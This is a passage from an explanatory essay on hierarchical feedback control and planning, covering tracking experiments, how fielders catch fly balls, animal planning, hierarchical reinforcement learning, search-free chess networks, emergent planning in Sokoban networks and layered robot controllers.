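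These experiments are good evidence that perceptions organize coordinated movement, but weaker evidence that the loops are stacked, since a single layer with the same sensors can often produce identical movements. In Marken's later experiment, *Degrees of Freedom in Behavior*, people controlled a cursor in two dimensions at once, and a model with two loops side by side was enough to reproduce what they did.

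In *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013) tested the order of the levels. Sixteen students watched a shape jump around four positions on a screen. The shape could be a circle or a square, move clockwise or anticlockwise, and run through small, medium and large sizes in either of two orders. From time to time, the computer switched one of these features, and the student could switch it back by pressing a mouse button. On each trial, the student had to keep one feature in a required state, such as clockwise motion. Each picture lasted 50, 100, 200 or 450 milliseconds.

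Because the response was always the same button press, any difference in speed had to come from perceiving the feature. Marken and colleagues predicted that students could control shape at the fastest rates, motion only at slower ones, and sequence only at the slowest. They left out two students who had scored below chance on several trials, and the results of the remaining 14 fit the prediction. At 50 milliseconds, students controlled shape better than motion and motion better than sequence. Control of motion stopped improving significantly once the pictures lasted 200 milliseconds, while control of sequence improved significantly only at 450.

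The experiment rules out the idea that complex behaviour is slow only because the commands to the muscles take longer. But many other theories also allow complex patterns to take longer to recognize, and Marken and colleagues cite older studies that had already shown that they do. The design also could not test whether higher loops act by setting the references of lower ones. In their diagram of the task, the loops for shape, motion and sequence all connect directly to the button.

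For the same reason, we can't tell from the experiment whether each level of the human hierarchy runs three or four times slower than the one below, as it should according to the algebra. In Powers's final list, sequence is five levels above shape. At a factor of three per level, sequence should be 243 times slower, so a person who needed 450 milliseconds per picture for sequence would need less than 2 for shape, which is faster than anyone can see. Either the slowdown per level is smaller, or people don't control these features through a single chain of loops.

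### Catching a fly ball

Tracking tasks are so simple that prediction adds little. A baseball fielder running to catch a high ball seems to face a harder problem. The obvious explanation of how fielders do this is that they estimate the ball's path, predict where it will land and run there.

The physicist Seville Chapman noticed in 1968 that the fielder could manage without the landing point. Ignore air resistance and let T be the ball's total flight time, v its horizontal speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. After t seconds, the ball's height is ½gt(T − t), and its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). Someone standing at the landing point sees the ball at an angle α above the horizon, where

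tan α = height / distance = gt / 2v

The ball's image therefore rises at a constant rate, as measured by tan α. The rate changes for anyone standing elsewhere in line with the ball's flight. The table gives tan α for a ball that lands 60 metres away after four seconds.

| Where the fielder stands | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres too close | 0.42 | 0.98 | 2.94 |
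| At the landing point | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 10 metres too far back | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

If the image speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if the image slows down, it will land in front. A single loop can use this. Its perception is the acceleration of the image, its reference is zero, and its output is running backwards or forwards. A fielder who keeps the acceleration at zero will be where the ball comes down. Psychologists call this strategy *optical acceleration cancellation*.

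Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed a different rule in 1995. The fielder runs so that the ball's image follows a straight line across the background, which means its sideways angle grows in proportion to its upward angle. Under this *linear optical trajectory* rule, the fielder also doesn't need to predict where the ball will land.

For ordinary fly balls, all three accounts predict successful catches and similar running paths. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) made the predictions differ by changing the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The participants were eight baseball players and four softball players from university teams (The Brown Daily Herald, *Brown study uses virtual reality to challenge popular baseball lore*, 2010). They wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a space 40 feet square (Brown Alumni Magazine, *How to Catch a Fly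 Ball*, 2010) while the researchers recorded the positions of their heads and gloves.

If the virtual ball suddenly starts to fall more slowly than it would under gravity, a fielder who has already predicted the landing point keeps running there. A fielder who cancels optical acceleration sees the ball's image speed up and backs away at once. One who keeps the image on a straight line also has to change direction sideways, because the sideways angle must stay in proportion to the upward one.

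The players moved as optical acceleration cancellation predicts, and Fink and colleagues found that the results contradicted both rival theories. William Warren, who led the work, told Brown University (2010) that the finding contradicted popular theories that people carry a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads. McBeath had proposed the rival straight-line rule, but Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) note that fielders also cancel optical acceleration when they chase pop-ups, which can follow very irregular paths.

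Researchers still disagree about exactly which variable fielders control. Marken's model controls the ball's upward speed in the visual field and its sideways angle, and it produces running paths that look like those of real catchers. Holding the upward speed constant also keeps the upward acceleration at zero, so this account is hard to distinguish from the one in which fielders cancel the acceleration. In both accounts, the fielder uses feedback and doesn't need to know where the ball will land.

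The virtual-reality test was fair, but it involved twelve skilled players who could watch the ball throughout a short run. A fielder chasing a very deep ball may have to turn away from it and sprint, and a control loop can't cancel an acceleration that the fielder can't see.

Belousov and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, explained why catchers might use feedback rules in some cases and prediction in others. They gave a simulated catcher a model of the ball, noisy vision and a delay, and computed its best movements. When the catcher had enough time to watch the ball, these movements matched the known feedback rules, including optical acceleration cancellation. It relied more on prediction when its reaction time was long compared with the flight, or when its vision was noisy compared with the randomness of the ball's motion.

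This result makes Warren's conclusion less secure, because a catcher that computes its movements from a model of the ball can look just like one that runs a simple loop. The loop is still the simpler explanation, and the simulation provides no evidence about what human brains compute. But a fielder's path to a ball that stays in view may not be enough to show which method the fielder is using.

### Animals that predict and plan

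Insects that catch flying prey face a faster version of the fielder's problem. One solution, which guided missiles also use, is *proportional navigation*. The pursuer turns at a rate proportional to how fast its line of sight to the target is rotating. If the line of sight stops rotating while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course. This is a feedback loop whose reference is zero rotation. Fabian and colleagues reported in 2018 that it explains the attack paths of two species of predatory fly.

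Mischiati and colleagues (2015), in *Internal models direct dragonfly interception steering*, recorded the head and body movements of dragonflies attacking prey. When a dragonfly's body turned, its head moved to keep the image of the prey from shifting. The head moved with almost no lag, too quickly for the dragonfly to have seen a shift and reacted. The researchers concluded that the dragonfly predicts both the prey's motion and the effects of its own movements, and uses vision mainly to correct for surprises.

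So even an insect's nervous system seems to contain predictive models. Theorems about controllers don't require such models, since proportional navigation works without them, but they may have evolved where they made interception faster or more accurate. The dragonfly still isn't planning in the narrow sense, since nothing in the experiment indicates that it compares courses of action before choosing one.

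Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which hunt other spiders, are better candidates. Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species of *Portia* and its relatives in 2016. Each spider started on top of a tower surrounded by water, where it could see two boxes, one containing prey. To reach the prey, it had to climb down and choose between two roundabout walkways. From the ground it could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had to pass the entrance to the wrong walkway first. All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

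A loop that always reduced the distance to the prey would fail here, just as it would behind a U-shaped wall. The spider must store something about the route before it leaves the tower, but it might not need to imagine two journeys. It could trace the walkway backwards with its eyes from the prey to the ground, remember where the walkway began, and then head for that spot. This would still be a search for a route before acting, but a very small one, and the spider would then have only a simple target to approach.

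Other researchers have studied when an animal would benefit from planning. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators in complex naturalistic environments*, simulated prey that had to reach safety while a predator hunted them. Some of the prey imagined possible futures and picked the best, while others repeated sequences of moves that had worked before. Planning brought little benefit when the animals could see only a short distance, as in water, or when their surroundings were very open or very cluttered.

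Planning gave the greatest advantage on land with a mixture of open ground and cover, like a savanna. There, the prey could see the predator from far away and use obstacles to break its line of sight, so different routes led to very different results. In open ground the prey had nowhere to hide, and in dense cover it rarely saw far enough ahead for planning to be worthwhile. The simulation offers a plausible explanation of why habits or feedback loops might be enough for many animals and not for others, but it doesn't establish that planning evolved because of this advantage.

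Brain recordings offer more direct evidence, but they are easy to overinterpret. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, cells that normally signal its location may briefly signal places further along one arm and then the other. Many researchers took this as a sign that the rat was considering its options. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (Vollan et al., 2025) found that such signals sweep outward, alternating between left and right, even when the rat has no choice to make. The sweeps also reach places that the rat has never visited and can't enter. The brain seems to scan the rat's surroundings continually, and a planner could use the results, but the alternation alone doesn't prove that the rat is comparing plans.

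### Controlling a variable and being built of controllers

In tracking experiments, a correlation of −0.99 between the hand and a disturbance is strong evidence that a person is controlling the cursor, but it doesn't show what mechanism the person uses. Bourbon and Powers's loop would produce that correlation, and so would a planner that revised its plan many times a second.

Before a tracking run begins, the person also has to understand the instructions and agree to follow them. The models represent the result as one fitted number, the reference. Bourbon and Powers explicitly set aside the question of where the reference comes from or what physical form it takes. According to PCT, higher loops set it, but no experiment described here has traced the path from a spoken request, through several levels of references, to the hand.

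Parker suggests disturbing perceptions at several supposed levels of the same task and measuring how long people take to respond to each disturbance. If higher levels act through lower ones, people should take longer to correct disturbances at the higher levels, and the lower loops should keep working in the meantime. A more direct test would be to find a reference signal in an animal's nervous system and change it without changing what the animal senses. The animal should then move until its perception matches the new value, and resist any disturbance that pushes the perception away from that value.

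Kennaway intervened directly in Archy's stack when he switched its height loop off and on. A comparable demonstration in an animal, at several levels of the same task, would be much stronger evidence for a stack than another close match between a model and a person's hand movements.

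## Trained systems with no planner built in

Researchers can read any signal inside a trained network and change it while the network runs, which they can rarely do in an animal. Training also does much of the work that Kennaway and the other robot builders did by hand, because it can find responses that no designer chose. Researchers need to establish whether such systems can match planners without a built-in planner, and whether any that succeed do so because training has produced a planner inside them.

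### Learning to set goals for a lower level

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error. The system follows a *policy*, a rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes the policy to increase a numerical reward. A hierarchical version, in which a higher policy sets goals for a lower one, is the trained system most similar to a stack.

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) divided a 32-by-32 maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on. Every region at every level had a "manager" that could tell the level below to move the agent north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the region. Only the lowest level moved the agent directly.

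A lower manager earned its reward for carrying out its command, even if the command was a mistake, so the lower levels could become competent before the agent had found the goal. Each manager also received only as much detail about the maze as its own choices required. A driver's speed loop is similar. It tracks its reference speed whether or not that speed suits the traffic, and it receives no information about the gap to the next car.

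Dayan and Hinton's system was slower at first than an ordinary single-level ("flat") learner, because many of its small moves served no useful command. Later it improved much faster, and the same thing happened after they moved the goal. They credited better exploration, since one high-level command could send the agent straight to another part of the maze. The system needed no map and no explicit model of where each action led. They made little effort to tune either learner, so the comparison is rough.

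Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to a simulated four-legged robot with a system called HIRO. Every few steps, typically ten, the higher policy chooses a goal g, which is a desired change in the position of the robot's body and limbs. The lower policy receives the present state s and the goal, and moves the joints. If the new state is s′, the lower policy's reward and its goal for the next step are

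reward = −|s + g − s′|

g′ = s + g − s′

In control terms, s + g is the reference and g′ is the remaining error. The lower policy therefore takes an error as input and earns more reward the smaller it makes the next error.

If we consider only position along a corridor, the robot starts at 2 metres and the higher policy sets a goal of +3, which makes the reference 5 metres. The robot's first step takes it to 2.4, so the goal becomes +2.6 and the reward is −2.6. HIRO stores this step and later trains on it. Its lower level estimates the total future reward from each action. If the estimate was −25 for this action and is −20 for the situation after it, and future rewards are discounted by 1 per cent per step, a better estimate for the action is −2.6 + 0.99 × (−20) = −22.4. Training therefore moves the estimate from −25 towards −22.4, then adjusts the lower policy towards the actions with the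 highest estimates.

The higher policy learns in the same way, but each of its records covers ten steps and contains the reward from the task itself. These records go out of date as the lower policy improves. Early in training, a goal of +3 might have moved the robot only half a metre because the lower policy could hardly walk. A higher policy that learned from this record later would choose goals as if +3 still moved the robot only half a metre.

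HIRO therefore changes the goal in the old record. It tries ten candidates: the original goal, the distance the robot actually moved, and eight random values near that distance. It keeps the goal that would bring the current lower policy closest to repeating the old joint movements. In this example, the corrected record would probably pair a goal of about +0.5 with a move of half a metre.

A robot that always reduced its distance to the target would fail three of the test tasks. The robot had to go round a U-shaped corridor in the first, push a block aside rather than walk straight ahead, which would jam it in the way, in the second, and push a block into a chasm and walk across in the third. HIRO's best policies succeeded in 99, 92 and 66 per cent of attempts respectively, while a flat policy made almost no progress.

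The higher policy responds to each state with a goal and doesn't simulate a route, so it works like a universal plan that training has filled in. This shows that a two-level reactive system can get out of a detour trap, but HIRO had trained on these layouts for up to ten million steps. The result would be much stronger if the robot could do the same in a building it had never entered.

HIRO's design also doesn't guarantee that its lower policy acts as a feedback loop, because nothing forces the policy's output to oppose the error. Verduzco-Flores, Dorrell and De Schutter (2020) stayed closer to a stack in *A differential Hebbian framework for biologically-plausible motor control*. In one of their models, reinforcement learning chooses only the desired value, and a true feedback controller reaches it. They argue that this simplifies the learning problem.

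Their controllers also learn their own wiring. In its basic form, the rule for the connection from an error e to an output c is

change in strength = −α × (rate of change of e now) × (rate of change of c a moment ago)

where α sets the speed of learning. If the error falls just after the output rises, the connection grows, so that the same error will later call up the output that reduces it. Kennaway had to enter such signs into his robot's table by hand. The rule breaks down when an output reduces the error in one situation and increases it in another, and there Verduzco-Flores and colleagues add a reinforcement learner that picks a suitable configuration for each situation. They demonstrated all this on pendulums and other simple systems, as a proof of concept.

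### Where the advantage of hierarchy comes from

A flat policy that sees the full state can in principle do as well as any hierarchy, just as a single controller with both sensors could replace two stacked loops. HIRO's large advantage over flat learners therefore needed explaining. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for an explanation using four tasks with the same simulated robot.

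A hierarchy might make it easier for an agent to learn from experience, or it might help the agent collect more useful experience. To separate these effects, researchers trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical agent HIRO. The shadow drew 30 per cent of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. If goals made learning easier, the shadow should have lagged behind. When its training added up rewards over three steps instead of one, it did about as well as HIRO in three of the four tasks and slightly worse in the fourth.

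Nachum and colleagues then gave flat agents better ways to explore. In one method, the robot switched at random between an agent that pursued the task and another that walked to random places. In the other, five agents that all pursued the task took turns. Keeping each agent in control for several steps was important because it made the robot travel instead of trembling in place. Each method matched HIRO in three of the four tasks. The researchers concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration. They limited this conclusion to the designs and tasks they had tested, and noted that they had not examined whether hierarchy helps transfer skills to new tasks.

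In later work on *offline* learning, where a system learns from a fixed recording of behaviour and cannot explore, hierarchies still did better than flat policies on long tasks. Exploration therefore can't be the whole explanation for their advantage. Zhou and Kao (2025) examined why hierarchies still helped in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*.

Part of the reason is that distant goals give a weak signal. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 1 and each step of delay takes off 1 per cent. Wasting a step lowers the value by about 0.009 if the goal is 10 steps away, but by only about 0.00007 if it is 500 steps away, a difference easily lost among the errors of a learned estimate. A lower policy with a nearby goal avoids this problem. In one maze, a flat policy reached 16 per cent of its goals. Judging its actions by nearby goals raised this to 55 per cent, and the hierarchy reached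 90 per cent. Zhou and Kao traced much of the remaining gap to the recordings, in which most actions are good ways to reach wherever the robot went shortly afterwards, but few are good ways to reach somewhere far away.

Researchers trained a lower policy to reach nearby intermediate goals, then taught a flat policy to imitate it while aiming at the distant goal. In the largest maze for a simulated humanoid, the flat policy succeeded in 35 per cent of attempts, compared with 12 per cent for the best earlier method, which was hierarchical. On most other tasks it matched or beat that method. The finished system therefore did not need the intermediate goals that had helped train it.

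In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would make this help unnecessary. They recorded up to a billion steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks included moving eight cubes with a robot arm and solving a puzzle in which each button also changes its neighbours. Four standard flat methods levelled off far below full success, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger didn't solve the problem.

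The proposed cause is that each estimate is learned partly from the next one, so errors build up along the chain. A task of 4,096 steps has 4,096 links if the system learns one step at a time, but only 64 if it learns in blocks of 64. Only a method that both shortened the chain and used two levels of policy made real progress on all four tasks, and even it did not master them all. Zhou and Kao did not test their flat policy at this scale, so it is not known whether imitation could replace the second level there too.

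*Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) describes a two-level method that scored highest overall among the methods compared on a standard set of tasks, with its largest gains in long-distance navigation. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) points out that when the levels are separate, the lower policy will pursue a wrong goal as readily as a right one.

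*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) shows that committing to a goal can hurt both what a system learns and how well it performs once trained. If HIRO's robot slips just after the higher policy has set a goal, it pursues that goal for the rest of the ten steps, whereas a driver's distance loop revises its speed reference continuously. Commitment does help exploration, but the trained hierarchies might do better if, after training, they worked more like Powers's loops. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write that it is still unclear what makes a hierarchy good or which problems it helps with.

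### Chess without search

Chess allows a more direct comparison with planners, because the strongest programs examine many thousands of possible continuations before each move. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play without this search. They took ten million games from an online chess site and used Stockfish, a leading search program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, which gave about 15 billion examples. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, to predict these estimates. The largest version had 270 million adjustable numbers.

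The network scores every legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest score. In fast online games against people, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site it reached only 2299, but the two ratings are hard to compare because people and programs mostly play in separate pools. The fairest comparison is a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues held among programs.

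| Program | Searches through continuations | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's value network alone | No | 1853 |
| The 270-million transformer | No | 2299 |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2502 |
| Stockfish with 0.05 seconds of search | Yes | 2706 |

By the usual rating formula, a 407-point gap means the transformer would score about 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish. AlphaZero, an earlier program from the same company, was about 650 rating points stronger with search than with its network alone.

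The transformer also needed help with tasks that involve more than one position. Its input was only the current board, so it couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. In overwhelmingly winning positions, where it rated nearly every move equally good, it could play on without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues added a special rule for each problem, and the second rule used Stockfish.

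The network still shows how much a fixed set of responses can achieve. Ginsberg's counting argument rules out a compact rule for an arbitrary task, but chess evidently has enough structure for a network with 270 million parameters to play well in positions that were not in its training data. Stockfish did the planning beforehand. Its 15 billion estimates, at 0.05 seconds each, took the equivalent of about 24 years of search on a single processor, and training compressed the results into the network's parameters.

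Whether the finished player plans depends on how strictly one reads the definition. It predicts an outcome for each move and compares the outcomes, which is a very limited form of planning. But it never generates a sequence of moves, and a version that Ruoss and colleagues trained to output a move directly also played well.

Each layer of such a network transforms numbers from the layer before and passes them on. Unlike a level in a stack of feedback loops, it has no reference value and doesn't sense and correct the effect of its output. If anything here is a controller, it is the whole network, whose moves change the chess position it next receives as input. The success of networks with many layers is therefore no evidence that a tall stack of simple feedback loops could do the same.

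Researchers have since improved players both with and without planning. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, changed how the network represents the relations between squares and matched the earlier transformer with a thirtieth of the computation. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, added planning to a transformer, either by having it guide a search or by training it to write out a small search tree before moving. Both methods made it substantially stronger, which shows that planning can still improve on a good set of stored responses.

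### Plans inside a Sokoban network

A network might also search internally without being designed to. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which some bad pushes can't be undone. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play it using only reinforcement learning. The network had no built-in search procedure or model of the game. It had three layers with memory and ran through them three times before each move.

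The network did better than designs with planning structures built in. It also solved more puzzles when the experimenters made it wait a few steps before its first move. A fixed table of responses gains nothing from waiting, so the network's behaviour was cognitive by Ginsberg's definition. But this improvement isn't enough to determine what the network does while it waits.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network of this design using *probes*, simple formulas that predict a particular fact from a network's internal signals. For each square of the puzzle, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which side, and another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. The probes were much more accurate with the network's internal signals than with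 the picture of the puzzle, so the network had worked out much of its future path before moving.

When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, the network had 15 extra passes through its layers, and the probes' predictions became more accurate over those passes. The plans and the benefit from waiting appeared at about the same time during training.

A signal that predicts future moves might still play no part in choosing them. To test this, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. When they altered the player's internal signals to represent the long route instead of the short one, the player usually took the long route, so the signals helped to cause its moves. The same kind of intervention would settle whether an animal has a stack of references, if anyone could carry it out.

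In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues independently found that they could read future moves from such a network and redirect it by changing the signals. Their network had only 1.29 million adjustable numbers. In difficult positions it sometimes walked in small circles, which used up moves but gave it more passes before it had to commit to a push. The network could originally handle only 10 by 10 grids, but they modified it to solve some much larger puzzles.

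In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and co-authors traced part of the mechanism. Some signals represent moving in a given direction from a given square. Fixed connections extend these signals from square to square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, until the paths meet. If a path runs into a wall, its signal weakens and the network backtracks. When two paths compete, the network keeps the one with the stronger signal.

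The network meets even the narrow definition of planning, because it develops alternative courses of action and chooses among them before acting. Unlike a textbook search, it works on each box separately and has no single representation of the whole puzzle. It also fails on some hard puzzles that an exhaustive search would eventually solve.

In Sokoban, a system with no built-in planner succeeded by learning to plan. The 2025 theorem on world models had left open whether a competent agent would use its model to plan, and this system does. The result doesn't show that every capable network contains a planner, because it comes from one design in one game, and that design runs its layers several times per move, which suits step-by-step search.

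### Looking ahead in a chess network

A transformer goes through its layers only once per move, so it has less room to search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong program that normally combines the network with search. They ran the network alone on puzzles that it solved but a weaker network got wrong.

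In many of these positions, the best line consists of a move, the opponent's reply and a second move. When Jenner and colleagues replaced the signals on the second move's target square with signals from a different position, this hurt the network's choice of the *first* move far more than doing the same on most other squares. They also found components that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions with one clearly best line, a probe could identify the network's best second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

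This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. Because the puzzles were selected, it doesn't show how often the network does so, and following one line of play isn't the same as comparing several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the same network represents positions up to seven moves ahead and more than one line of play, though how far it looked depended heavily on the position. Nobody has shown that the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues works the same way.

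### Robots with a reasoning model on top

Robot builders have returned to an arrangement much like the three-layer architectures of the 1990s, but with trained networks in place of most hand-written parts. The company Figure described such a system for its humanoid robots in *Helix* (February 2025) and extended it in *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026). A large vision-language model interprets the scene and the instruction. In the first version, it updated its output seven to nine times a second. A smaller network uses that output and the robot's sensor readings to set target joint positions 200 times a second. In the 2026 version, a third network, running 1,000 times a second, moves the joints towards those targets while keeping the robot balanced.

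The two lower levels come close to a stack, since one sets references that the other tracks. Their update rates differ by a factor of five, in line with the engineers' rules of thumb, although an update rate is not quite the same as a response time. Figure reports that the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a continuous run of about four minutes, but the company chose the demonstration and published no failure rate.

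The slow model at the top may not be a planner. As Figure describes it, the model passes down a list of numbers that summarizes what the robot should do, and nothing in that description requires it to compare alternatives. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, described a single model in *π0.5* (2025) that first names the next subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then generates about a second of movement. It cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Choosing the next subtask from the current view can be a learned response, like HIRO's choice of a goal.

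Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) separates planning from movement control more clearly. One model plans a series of steps in words, can look up information on the web, and checks progress. It sends one instruction at a time to a second model, which controls the movements. In one of the company's examples, the robot has to sort rubbish by local rules, so the first model looks up the rules before sending instructions. The second model also writes short notes to itself before the robot moves, so some of the planning may happen there too.

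*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compared a learned robot controller working alone with the same kind of controller directed by a planning model. In five trials with a real robot, the controller alone put 3 of 15 fruits in the right place, a simple two-level system put 9, and a carefully designed one put 12. The best system also had a detector that gave its upper level feedback on whether a step had succeeded. Five trials are few, but the gap between 3 and 12 is large, and it is evidence that the lower controller hadn't learned to plan well enough to replace the planning model.

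The lower levels still handle a great deal without help. *Hierarchical generative modelling for autonomous robots* (Yuan, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated humanoid with a policy for choosing subtasks, a learned policy for walking and handling objects, and ordinary feedback control at the joints. The robot kept going after pushes, on a slope, on a slippery plate, and after the experimenters removed its right foot, though it had met none of these conditions in training. Yuan and colleagues credit the middle level with recovering from the pushes and the joint controllers with absorbing sudden impacts.

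Putting a reasoning model above feedback loops also brings back the problem of delay. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse what happens when an AI system can change a controller's settings, switch between controllers or revise their goals while they run. Each of these can be safe alone if the changes are slow enough, but together they can make the system unstable. By the earlier rule for a single loop, a reasoning model that takes two seconds to respond and corrects errors in proportion to their size must keep its gain below about 0.8 per second, or the swings will grow. The loops below must handle any faster corrections.
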